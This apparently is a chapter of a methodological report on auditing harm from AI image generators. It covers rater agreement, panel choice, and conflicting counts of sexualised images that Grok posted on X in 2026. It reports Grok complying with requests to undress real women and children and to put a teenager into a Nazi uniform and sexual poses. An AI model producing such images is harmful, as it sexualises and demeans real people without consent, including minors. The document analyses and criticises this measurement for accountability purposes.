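Under the DIVE instructions, raters decided for themselves what counts as harm. In July 2026, Xu and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach in their study of images of blind people and people with dwarfism. Researchers who had worked with these communities for years tested several generators, noted recurring faults, and wrote rules covering six harms for each community. Community members supplied 400 prompts per community, describing everyday scenes in which they would like to see themselves. Three generators each made one image per prompt.

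Five disability experts then coded the images. The researchers chose not to ask community members, to spare them from seeing hundreds of demeaning pictures of people like themselves.

When three of the experts judged whether the same 100 images for each community were safe or unsafe, kappa was 0.65 for images meant to show blind people and 0.97 for images meant to show people with dwarfism. Agreement on the dwarfism images was so high partly because nearly every fault in that sample was that no one in the image had dwarfism, which is easy to see. For distorted bodies in the images of blind people, kappa was only 0.41. A single expert coded each image in the full set, so the share of images of blind people that broke the rules might have been a few points different with another expert.

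These kappas can't be set directly against DIVE's 0.24, which comes from a different statistic, a five-point scale and images chosen for being contentious. But they do suggest that some disagreement about harm goes away once somebody writes down what to look for. (How far annotators agree in other image studies is a separate question.)

Xu and colleagues' results also show a weakness in general panels, since a panel balanced by age, gender and ethnicity may well contain nobody with dwarfism. If every member rated a picture of an adult with dwarfism in a toddler's clothes as harmless, the published ratings would show perfect agreement. For harms like this, an auditor needs rules or raters from the community concerned. Xu and colleagues do not say who should have the authority to change such rules, which determine what a filter blocks.

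### One number, and who chooses the raters

One objection to reporting disagreement is that somebody eventually has to decide. A filter either blocks an image or lets it through, and a regulator can't easily use 1,000 bar charts to compare two products. A company could also answer any criticism by saying that people disagree.

A more worrying version of this objection is that if the result depends on who rates the images, a company can choose lenient raters. The averages for harm to oneself in DIVE ranged from 0.77 among White raters to 1.20 among Black raters, so a company could lower its score just by changing whom it recruits. With model annotators, it wouldn't need to recruit anyone. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used four models to judge medical answers from AI systems. Changing the judge moved a system's share of appropriate answers by up to about 20 percentage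 points, and the ranking changed when the researchers excluded the judge from each system's own provider. There was only one judge per provider, so the study can't establish favouritism as the cause, but a company could exploit the effect either way.

The best way to guard against a convenient choice of raters is to select the panel before anyone sees the images, have it rate every company's images without knowing whose they are, and publish the full distribution of ratings. Publishing only a single score per image makes such a choice much easier to hide and loses important information about how much the raters disagreed.

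Suppose a panel of 30 people rates two images. Image A is a cartoon of a man with a bleeding nose, and Image B shows worshippers of a minority religion as a street gang.

| Rating | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (not at all harmful) | 6 people | 22 people |
| 1 | 18 people | 0 people |
| 2 | 6 people | 1 person |
| 3 | 0 people | 0 people |
| 4 (completely harmful) | 0 people | 7 people |
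| Mean rating | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share giving 3 or 4 | 0% | 23% |

The two images have the same mean rating, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. Most people find the first slightly unpleasant. Most find nothing wrong with the second, but seven give it the highest possible harm rating. If those seven are the only members of that religion on the panel, their ratings provide information the other 23 people couldn't. If they have nothing obvious in common, an auditor should read their comments before deciding anything. The distribution is therefore most useful with a description of who gave which ratings.

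A small panel could miss the problem. Five people drawn at random from these 30 would include none of the seven about 24% of the time.

An auditor who needs a single number can still report, for instance, the share of images that at least a fifth of the panel rated 3 or 4. Image B would count towards this share and image A would not. The cutoff is a value judgement, but readers can see it, and anyone who prefers a tenth or a half can recalculate the share from the published ratings.

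### What fixing the panel involves

At a minimum, the auditor would have to decide the panel's size and make-up, the instructions and the grounds for excluding a rater. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) shows that it is feasible to recruit a large panel with a declared make-up. The study recruited 23,404 people in 22 groups, defined by location, age, ethnicity and political affiliation, to evaluate 28 language models.

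Ideally, the same people would rate every product. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used text datasets to simulate how many ratings are needed to show that one model matches human judgement better than another. For one measure based on majority votes, 500 ratings seemed to be enough, but it needed 2,500 once the simulation allowed for different people having rated different batches. Pandita and colleagues point out that this correction requires lasting identifiers for raters, which many datasets lack.

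They also found that, in a dataset of offensive text with raters from 21 countries, majority-vote accuracy needed 10,000 ratings to reveal the difference, while measures that used the spread of ratings needed 1,000, with 60 to 100 people rating each item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, rating fewer items as many as 100 times each can give more repeatable results. Neither study used images, but the statistical problem is the same.

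Rastogi and colleagues paid each rater $22.50, so the ratings in DIVE cost at least $14,000. That is a small expense for a company selling an image generator, but it might be a lot for a charity auditing one.

Even a fixed panel's ratings will vary somewhat, because people don't always rate the same image the same way. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator re-rated some images after six months. The weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, and most changes were one step on the scale. If a panel re-rated a few of the previous year's images each year, an auditor could tell a change in the raters from a change in the product.

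However, an auditor can't use a panel for the nurse's image, because showing a nude picture of her to 30 strangers would hurt her again.

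## What counts as one case, tested on the Grok images of 2026

In 2026, journalists and researchers had to count hundreds of thousands of images like the nurse's, and they used software to examine most of them. They all studied pictures that the chatbot Grok had posted from one public account. The share counted as sexualised ranged from 3% to 85%, depending on who was counting and when.

### From an edit button to millions of images

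Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and has its own account on X, Musk's social network. Users can publicly ask the account to alter a picture, and it posts the result as a public reply. It could do this from about April 2025, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canadian privacy law. In July a new model was better at keeping faces recognisable in edited photographs. On 23 and 24 December xAI added a button for editing images on X, including pictures that other people had posted. The companies told the Commissioner that they learned on 28 December that users were making sexual images of people without their consent.

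Three days later Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and demand for its images rose sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date. Many users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in sexual poses.

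X responded on 8 or 9 January (reports differ by a day) by limiting the account's image-making to paying users. On 14 or 15 January it announced that the account would no longer put real people into bikinis or similar clothing. Neither change applied to Grok's separate app and website. The lawsuits continue. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that in November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

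### Five counts of one account

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published the first large count. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) counted pictures that showed somebody in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. The Times used two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to classify pictures as sexual or not. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, sampled 20,000 images at random and scaled its results up to the 4.6 million that Grok had posted over 11 days. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a 24-hour count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

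The last count came much later, in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), which studied public conversations from February and March. It counted a conversation only if a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied.

The table's details of the Center's count come from news coverage, mainly Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. A dash means that the coverage of a count omits that detail.

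| | Bouchaud, AI Forensics | Conger and colleagues, New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Oh | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 25 Dec–1 Jan | 1–7 Jan, scaled up to 31 Dec–8 Jan | 29 Dec–8 Jan | 24 hours, 5–6 Jan | 19 Feb–27 Mar |
| Sample | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 | – | 50,041 |
| Unit | Image | Image | Image | Image | Conversation in which Grok made an image |
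| Definition | Person in minimal attire | Sexualised image of a woman | Photorealistic person in a sexual position or revealing clothing, or imagery of sexual fluids | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" | Explicit request for an intimate image of a real person, and Grok complied |
| Classifier | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Two AI models | An AI tool | – | Qwen3.5 |
| Human check | 100 images | A selection | – | – | All 2,643 conversations the model flagged |
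| Result | 53% | At least 41%, or 1.8 million | 65%, or about 3 million | About 6,700 an hour | 2.94% to 3.05% |

The main difference between Bouchaud's 53% and the Times's 41% may be that Bouchaud counted men as well as women. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample, so pictures of women in minimal attire were about 43% of all the images. The close match with the Times's figure is partly luck, since the Times called its figure a minimum and analysed mostly different days. But a reader who saw only the two headline figures would think the groups disagreed about how common such pictures were.

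The Center's 65% is harder to reconcile with the Times's figure. If women made up 81% of the Center's sexualised images too, they would account for about 53% of its sample, still 12 points above the Times's figure. The Center counted "a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing", whereas the Times counted a picture only if its second model classified it as sexual. The Times article links to OpenAI's moderation tool, so OpenAI's definition of "sexual" may have set the threshold. The Center could therefore have counted a plain picture of a woman in a swimsuit that the Times left out.

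Musk's bikini picture would count for Bouchaud and, if it was realistic enough, for the Center. It wouldn't count for the Times, because he is not a woman. For Fontana and colleagues, it would depend on what somebody had asked Grok to do.

Of the three counts from January's first week, Oh's had the highest share of sexualised images but the lowest number per hour. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported Oh's calculation that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, well above the Center's share. The Times's 1.8 million images come to about 8,300 an hour and the Center's 3 million to about 11,400, both more than Oh's 6,700. If 6,700 was 85% of the total that day, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour, while the Times's total implies about 20,000. Oh may have measured a slower day or collected only some of the posts.

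A share can also hide a surge. Suppose half of Grok's images had been sexualised both before and after 31 December. The share would have stayed flat while the number of sexualised images rose from about 156,000 in nine days to 2.2 million.

### Images, requesters and victims

The January studies all counted images, which is a sensible way to measure what Grok produced but doesn't show how many people were pictured. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted photographs of themselves with harmless requests, such as to be shown as a ballerina. Other users then replied with their own requests. Under one such post, they asked for a Nazi uniform, a caricature involving Down syndrome, a tiny bikini, fishnet clothing and a sexual pose, and Grok complied every time.

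That makes at least five images but one victim. The "minimal attire" measure would count the bikini but not the Nazi uniform, and probably not the caricature, though both demeaned the same girl.

Fontana and colleagues published enough detail for a reader to count their cases in several ways.

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Conversations in which Grok met a request for an intimate image | 1,526 |
| Users who made those requests | 839 |
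| People shown, counted afresh in each conversation | 1,822 |
| Different people shown | Not known |

The 1,822 is the sum of the study's entries for people with different public roles. It is higher than the number of conversations because about 14% of conversations had more than one target, and higher than the number of victims because the same celebrities came up repeatedly, two of them in 28 conversations each.

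The unit matters for deciding how to respond, because a count of images wouldn't show how much of the abuse came from a few users. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56% of all cases, and the nine most active users accounted for 20%. Closing those nine accounts might have prevented a fifth of the abuse in the sample, if their owners hadn't come back under other names.

The OECD's monitor records the whole episode as one incident. The entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, covers about 3 million images. This is consistent with defining an incident as an event, and it avoids millions of separate entries. But a chart of incidents per month would give all those images the same weight as one forged invoice.

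X counted a different unit, the removed post. The company told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, based on reports from users in Canada. That number depends on whether users noticed and reported a picture, and whether X agreed with the report. It is also unclear whether Grok made all of the images. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce an equivalent figure for Grok's separate app and website.

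Even "removed" needs a definition. The Center found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Engadget adds that after X took down a post, anyone with the image's direct web address could still view it. A company that counts deleted posts could therefore report a very different removal rate from an auditor who counts unavailable images.

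### From 65% to 3%

The Center's 65% and the 3% from Fontana and colleagues come from different periods, so the gap between them doesn't show that a stricter definition eliminates 95% of the cases. By the time Fontana and colleagues began collecting data, X had introduced both restrictions, and only paying users could ask the account for images. They describe their result as a post-mitigation rate and say that, without earlier data of their own, they can't tell whether the abuse had increased or decreased.

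According to later figures in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the share of images with people in minimal attire fell from around half at the turn of the year to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The measure was much the same, so a large part of the gap between 65% and 3% probably reflects a real change in what Grok was posting. It is unclear how much of the rest comes from the definition.

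It is also unclear why the share fell. Verified users made 22% of the images before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards, so the people making requests changed along with the safeguards. The share also fell before or just as X announced the ban on revealing clothing. X may have switched on filters before announcing them, or the craze may have been fading. Only a comparison of similar requests from similar users, before and after, could show how well the filters worked.

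The definition must account for some of the gap, because Fontana and colleagues used one that leaves out several kinds of picture the Center would count, such as sexualised pictures of women who don't exist and pictures that Grok made sexual without being asked. Hao and colleagues would call the second kind harm amplification.

In other ways, though, it is broader than a test of clothing. About 20% of the cases involved changing the pose or camera angle, and 10% involved enlarging part of the body. A detector that checks only for bare skin could miss both.

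The kinds of clothing may have changed too. Conger and colleagues noticed in January that Grok had begun to ignore most requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Of the February and March cases, 54% involved a change into a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit, and 5% involved swimwear. These percentages cover only requests that Grok fulfilled, so they don't show what users wanted. Still, an auditor who tracked only bikinis could have reported a bigger improvement than there was.

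Isolating the effect of the definition would require applying two definitions to the same images. Fontana and colleagues could apply the Center's definition to their own sample. Applying theirs to the January images would require the requests as well as the images. X could supply both, but it turned down the group's application for research data in late 2025, and they collected conversations through ten accounts of their own instead.

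### How solid the 3% is

The range of 2.94% to 3.05% reflects two decisions about which cases to include and is not a margin of error. The higher figure covers all 1,526 confirmed cases, and the lower one leaves out 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Sampling error would add about 0.15 percentage points in each direction, and probably somewhat more because the software collected conversations in batches of about twenty.

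Labelling errors could matter much more. Qwen3.5, an open-source model that can process text and images, flagged 2,643 conversations. One person then reviewed all of them and rejected 42%, which lowered the rate from 5.3% of all conversations to the published 3.05%.

None of the January studies reported a check on this scale. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found that they confirmed the model's percentages. But when the true share is around half, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The check would have exposed a useless classifier, but probably not one whose percentages were off by five points.

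Fontana and colleagues also measured agreement between people. Three of them independently labelled 200 conversations, half of which the model had flagged. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.725 on whether the user had requested an intimate image and 0.736 on whether Grok had complied. They disagreed about whether some pictures were intimate, and whether some showed a real person or the same person as the original picture. Sometimes the original was missing.

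These results are fairly good for such a difficult judgement, but kappa would probably be lower in a random sample, where only about 3 in 100 conversations are cases. Only one person reviewed the 2,643 flagged conversations, to spare others from seeing them, so a different reviewer might have confirmed noticeably more or fewer than 1,526.

The cases that the model missed are a bigger worry. Fontana and colleagues think there were probably few, because the model's recall (the share of true cases it caught) was 0.985 for requests in the validation sample. One missed case out of about 66 would produce that figure. But the sample included only 100 conversations that the model had classified as harmless, compared with 47,398 in the full dataset. If the model missed one case in every 100 of those, there were about 470 more cases, and the true rate was about 4%. One missed case is very weak evidence,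 though, and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from barely over 3% to 8%.

Another 1,436 conversations were excluded because their pictures were no longer available. Users or X may have deleted some of the pictures because they were abusive. If all 1,436 conversations were cases, the rate would rise from 3.05% to 5.8%.

The findings about victims vary in reliability. The finding that 81% of the targets were feminine-presenting is reliable, because two annotators agreed very well on whether the people in the pictures presented as women or men (kappa 0.913), and the model matched their final labels 99.5% of the time. For a target's public role, such as celebrity or private individual, kappa was only 0.441, and the model was right just 52% of the time.

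This weakens the study's finding that private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets. Fontana and colleagues call that share conservative, because some people in other categories may really be private individuals. But the model could also have labelled little-known content creators as private individuals, so the true share could be higher or lower.

### What 101 images can support

The Center's most alarming figure, about 23,000 sexualised images of children, comes from 101 images in its sample of 20,000. Scaling up multiplies the uncertainty along with the count:

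Share in the sample: p = 101 / 20,000 = 0.505%

Standard error: √(p × (1 − p) / 20,000) = 0.050 percentage points

95% range: 0.505% ± 1.96 × 0.050 = 0.41% to 0.60%

Multiplying this by 4.62 million images gives roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The same calculation for the 12,995 sexualised images of any kind gives a proportionally much narrower range, 2.97 to 3.03 million, because sampling error is a smaller share of a count in the thousands than of a count of 101.

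The range accounts only for chance in which images were sampled. It is valid only if the sample was random and every label was correct, and it is hard to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in an altered picture. The estimate would drop to about 19,000 if 20 of the 101 were really young-looking adults, and would rise by about 3,000 if the software had missed a child in one of every thousand other sexualised images.

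Bouchaud's sample was also 20,000 images, but its numbers were quite different. The model classified about 2% of the images, roughly 400, as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. Chance could explain a count from about 19 to 41, which is far below 101. Differences in the dates, the definition or the age estimates could each explain the gap. The 2% category also covers 18-year-olds, who are legally adults, but AI Forensics later described the same 2% as people who appeared to be under 18.

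A journalist could thus report that 2%, 0.5% or 0.15% of Grok's images involved children, and each figure would have a source.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), a commentary on how the EU regulates online platforms, also states the Center's estimate more firmly than the Center did. It refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but 23,000 is the middle of the range, so the true number could well be lower. It also changes the category from sexualised images to abuse material. A realistic picture of a child in a swimsuit meets the Center's definition of a sexualised image, but a court might not consider it abuse material. Vergnolle's argument that X failed to assess the risk would be just as strong with the original wording.

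### The consent that nobody recorded

According to Engadget, the Center didn't take the prompts into account when it arrived at its figure of 3 million images. The total therefore combines altered photographs of real people with pictures that Grok invented from text. Because it also includes any such pictures that adults requested of themselves, it is not a count of non-consensual images.

The OECD's entry describes all of the same 3 million images as "non-consensual". The entry's text is marked as AI-generated, and the site warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view. But people have made similar changes. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada attributes to the Center an estimate of 3 million "sexualized deepfakes", and Fontana and colleagues describe the pictures as images of real people. These small changes in wording turn a count of what pictures show into a count of people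 wronged.

The OECD's wording is probably right about many of the images. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account and found that 95.3% were replies to other posts. In 97.5% of those replies, the user was responding to somebody else. However, these figures cover every kind of request, including questions. Bouchaud could say only that at least a quarter of the posts asked for an image, but AI Forensics' later policy brief describes all 50,000 as "prompting Grok for image generation".

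Fontana and colleagues came closest to coding consent, but they could infer it only from the user's wording. In 1,469 of the 1,526 cases, the user referred to the person in the picture as someone else. They took this to mean the image was probably non-consensual, but acknowledge that the wording proves nothing in any single case. For example, a user could write "me" about a stranger's photograph, or a performer's assistant could write "her" with the performer's approval.

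The Privacy Commissioner asked the companies how they obtained consent. They replied that they had no process for obtaining it and that responsibility lay mainly with users. The Commissioner concluded that the companies had not obtained valid consent, without ruling on individual pictures or taking a position on how many there were. This approach is a practical way to establish that a company broke the law, but it can't show whether one company's product is used for more abuse than another's.

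### Rules for the next count

Anyone counting such images should report at least the number of images, the number of requesters and, where possible, the number of different people shown. Giving each source photograph an anonymous code would let analysts link the images made from it. The girl in the thread that Bouchaud describes would then appear as one victim with at least five images, even if each request came from a different user.

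Reports should give every share with its total, its dates and who could use the tool at the time. When a company adds a safeguard, auditors should apply one unchanged definition to random samples from before and after. If they also change the definition, they should code the same images under both versions.

Case records need separate fields for what the user asked for and whether the person shown is real, in addition to the fields for content and consent. A report should call a total "non-consensual" only if someone has coded consent for the cases in it.

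Software can do the first sorting so that people don't have to look at most of the pictures. But a person should check random samples of both the images it passed and those it flagged, and the published rate should account for missed cases and false flags. When harm is rare, the sample of passed images has to be large, because a few misses per thousand can outnumber the cases found. Reports should give the range with any figure scaled up from a sample, even in the headline.

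Incident databases can keep treating an episode like this as one incident if they add fields for its size and for what the researchers measured. The OECD's entry might then record one incident with about 3 million sexualised images, an unknown number of victims, and no assessment of consent.

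## How far annotators agree about images and incident reports

Every count of the Grok images depended on a person or a model deciding whether a picture belonged in a category. If a second person would have decided differently, the count partly depends on who did the coding. Fontana and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well about what users had asked for but much less about the public roles of the people shown.

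Researchers judge agreement scores by two conventions. Xu and colleagues cite one in which a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is moderate, one between 0.61 and 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of incidents involving children, uses Krippendorff's stricter thresholds for alpha, which allow firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80. A score of 0.70 is therefore substantial under the first convention but supports only tentative conclusions under the second.

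Neither convention is enough to determine whether two companies can be compared, which also depends on how far apart their rates are and who codes the images. If the same people code both companies' images without knowing whose they are, a strict annotator raises both rates, and their order will usually stay the same. If each company employs its own annotators, any difference in strictness affects the gap between the rates. Two annotators who disagree about 4% of images can report rates 4 percentage points apart if one of them is always stricter. The rates of forbidden images that OpenAI published for the old and new versions of its product, 1.64% and 1.09%, are only about half a point apart.

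### Agreement by image category

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports kappas of about 0.85 for sexual and violent content, 0.80 for self-harm, 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate among eight annotators who shared a cultural background. *RISE* (2026) reports lower kappas among annotators from its own research team, with 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate.

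Published kappas for violence run from 0.37 to 0.85. Kappa falls when a sample has more borderline pictures or when the harm is rarer, so this range doesn't show that one team was careless. The order of the categories is more informative than the kappas themselves. Hate comes last in both sets of results, and sexual content is at or near the top. An annotator can see a naked body or a wound, but to call a picture hateful they have to know what a symbol means or guess what its maker intended.

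*AnimalFarm* (2026) is an audit of hateful images featuring characters such as animals with human traits. Two annotators labelled each image as hateful or not. They agreed on 96.0% of the images, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.562 because one label was far more common than the other. These figures imply that the more common label made up about 95% of all labels. In every 100 images, the annotators would have agreed on the rarer label for about three and disagreed on about four, so more than half of the images that received the rarer label from at least one annotator were in dispute.

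Most disputes were about ambiguous details, such as a choice of colour or a non-human character wearing clothes. The annotators rarely disagreed about pictures containing a noose or a slave market. A third annotator settled the disputed cases and called about two-thirds of them hateful, so the final labels depend noticeably on that person's judgement. Raw agreement was lower for images from editing and conversational tools (92.6%) than for images made from a text prompt (98.2%). A company that sells an editor might therefore get a less certain score than one that sells a text-to-image generator, even from the same annotators.

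Written rules help annotators agree most when they name something visible, such as the absence of anyone with dwarfism, which was easy for Xu and colleagues' experts to see. The DIVE raters, who had no such rules and judged deliberately contentious images, had a reliability of only 0.24.

On this evidence, an auditor could reasonably compare companies on explicit sexual content if one panel coded everything under the same written rules. The auditor might also be able to compare them on graphic violence, but should measure agreement on a pilot sample first. For hate and stereotypes, a panel of two or three people could support a claim about a large gap between companies, but probably not a small one.

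### What a uniform panel can prove

People with similar backgrounds may agree because they share a blind spot. The DIVE image that completely split Black and non-Black raters is an extreme example. A panel drawn from only one of these groups would have agreed perfectly, but on the opposite label from a panel drawn from the other.

High agreement within a panel shows that people like its members apply a rule in the same way, but other people may apply it differently, and the rule may not capture the harm.

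Leng and colleagues' two annotators each had at least a master's degree in computer science or a related field and had evaluated unsafe images before. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.719 for damaged images and 0.776 for gender bias. Their background qualifies them well to spot black patches and meaningless pixels but less well to judge bias, so the higher kappa for gender bias doesn't make those labels more trustworthy than the ones for damaged images.

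A uniform panel is sometimes the right choice, as with Xu and colleagues' disability experts. But an auditor who uses one should also have a second panel, with a different background, code a sample of the same images. If the members of each panel agree but the two panels disagree, the published rate depends on whom the auditor recruited.

### Coding incident reports

An annotator can see the whole image, but someone coding an incident usually has only a few news articles, whose writers may not have asked about the facts needed to apply the taxonomy.

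The developers of the CSET harm taxonomy, which has been applied to the AI Incident Database, revised its definitions, examples and procedures several times, partly to make annotators more consistent. They also added questions about the setting of each incident to focus annotators on the essential details. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reports that these changes reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators brought different cultural and personal experiences to the work. Intangible harm was particularly difficult because annotators struggled to tell whether it had definitely happened or only might have.

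AIAAIC's volunteers tested their taxonomy by making over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, in nine rounds between February and April 2024. They built a tool that showed the definitions beside drop-down menus, drew a diagram of each person's choices, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident. After annotating, the group discussed the incidents they had disagreed on and revised the taxonomy. Abercrombie and colleagues expected average alpha to rise towards 1 as the definitions improved and planned to use it to measure progress, but they published no value for it.

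Even a high alpha would have been hard to interpret, because nobody outside the working group had tried the taxonomy. People who spend weeks arguing about a definition tend to end up reading it the same way, even if the wording is no clearer. A better test would ask newcomers to apply the finished definitions to incidents the group had never discussed.

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, published agreement figures for their taxonomy of AI security incidents, which covers attacks on AI systems. Two of them coded 16 incidents and rewrote some of the questions as a result. Three of them then coded five incidents with the revised questions. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of codes that both coders chose divided by the number that either chose. If one coder records psychological, reputational and financial harm,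 and another records psychological and reputational harm and a loss of autonomy, they share two codes out of four and score 0.5.

The scores for the five incidents ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. The coders disagreed most over the harm fields. Two of the three had much less background in that area than the third, and Bieringer and colleagues concluded that coders need guidelines. Five incidents are too few to say much about any one field. But the coders had helped write the taxonomy, so company staff with a shorter introduction to it will probably agree no better about harm.

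The study by Jiao and colleagues is a stronger test of agreement. They collected 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed children, and two team members coded them independently. On a random sample of 150, before the coders discussed their differences, alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure that led to it, so the team treats its findings about failures as provisional. Coders also flagged plausible worst cases when a report didn't establish that harm had fully happened, and kappa for that flag was 0.58.

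Annotators agreed least when choosing between closely related categories, including improper and malicious use. This is a problem for classifying image-generator incidents, because Li and colleagues found that malicious use was the leading failure in incidents involving images. A chart of the types of harm people suffered could support tentative comparisons, but one that divides a company's incidents between bad intentions and carelessness would need more caution.

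### Whether models agree with people

Coding thousands of incidents by hand is expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models. Several teams have compared a model's codes with human codes for the same records.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classified how companies, courts and others responded to AI incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used a model to check each incident against a precise question, such as whether a self-driving vehicle had injured somebody. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) studied attempts to repair the harm in incidents recorded by AIAAIC.

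| | What was coded | Measure | People with each other | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Responses in 300 records | Jaccard | 0.66 | 0.76 and 0.81 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Injuries from self-driving vehicles | Kappa | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Chatbots and self-harm | Kappa | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| *What Comes After Harm?* | Reparative actions in 200 incidents | Percentage | 93% | 87% |
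| *What Comes After Harm?* | Stakeholders in the same incidents | Percentage | 90% | 79% |
| Bieringer and colleagues | AI security incidents | Jaccard | 0.71 | About 0.55 |

Scores can't be compared across rows, because the measures and tasks differ, but each row shows whether the model did better or worse than a second person. Most of the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. For example, *What Comes After Harm?* used GPT-4 Turbo, and Mengesha and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku. Current models may well do better.

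A model can agree with each of two people more than they agree with each other. This can happen if the model usually gives the standard reading of a record, which may itself be wrong, while each person departs from it more often. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, two people each depart from the standard reading in 20% of cases and the model does so in 5%, all independently. The two people will agree with each other 68% of the time, and the model will agree with each of them 77% of the time.

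Two features of Popchanovska and colleagues' test probably helped the model. The researchers chose the 300 records partly by the labels the model had already assigned, so records in which it had missed a rare category may be underrepresented. The annotators also read the model's list of the actions in each article instead of the article itself, so they couldn't notice anything the list left out. In a separate check, a different model compared 375 of the listed actions with the original articles and rated 86.7% of them faithful.

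Mengesha and colleagues describe their own test as a sanity check, since it involved only three or four human raters per question. For self-driving vehicles, the model was better than people at identifying the right victims (0.77 against 0.67) but much worse at recognising the right kind of event (0.51 against 0.80). The combined kappa of 0.69 would therefore badly mislead an analyst who needed only the event code.

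### Whether models agree with each other

There is less evidence on whether different models agree with each other, or whether one model agrees with itself across repeated runs. Agreement between models matters a great deal if rival companies code their incidents with different ones. Mengesha and colleagues ran a single model once and left both questions for later work. For images, the strictest of Friedrich and colleagues' four safety classifiers flagged about twice as many pictures as the most lenient, so two companies that chose different classifiers could report very different rates for identical output.

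When several models vote on a label, the majority can be wrong. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security risk. Sometimes two models outvoted the third, and sometimes all three chose different categories. The researchers then used human checks to estimate the precision of the final labels, which is the share of the cases in a category that belong there.

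Precision, the share of incidents given a label that belonged under it, was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into a model's input. It was 13% for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, a narrow technical category that the models confused with similar ones.

The category closest to image generators covers attempts to get past a safety filter by switching between words, pictures and other formats. Its precision was 44%. Lambros and Wilson point out that a person might reasonably classify a deepfake that evades a filter under this category, as misinformation or as deliberate abuse. Their 323 direct checks of precision all came from software security databases, and none came from the 342 news-based incidents, which are the ones that include deepfakes.

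### How false positives inflate a rare category

Low precision is mostly a problem for rare harms. Suppose a company receives 10,000 complaints about its image generator, including 3,000 about sexual images and 50 about forged medical records. For each category, a classifier catches 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other complaints.

| | Sexual images | Forged medical records |
|---|---|---|
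| True cases | 3,000 | 50 |
| True cases flagged | 2,700 | 45 |
| Other complaints wrongly flagged | 140 | 199 |
| Published count | 2,840 | 244 |
| Precision | 95% | 18% |

The count of sexual images is about 5% too low, while the count of forged records is nearly five times too high. The classifier is equally good at both tasks, but forged records are rare, so the complaints that could be mistaken for them far outnumber the real cases.

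The classifier's errors also distort comparisons between companies. A rival that also receives 10,000 complaints has 100 true cases of forged medical records. The same classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 198 other complaints, so the rival publishes a count of 288. It has twice as many forgeries as the first company, but its published count is only 18% higher.

If reviewers know the classifier's precision and its recall (here 90%), they can correct the count:

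true cases = flagged cases × precision / recall

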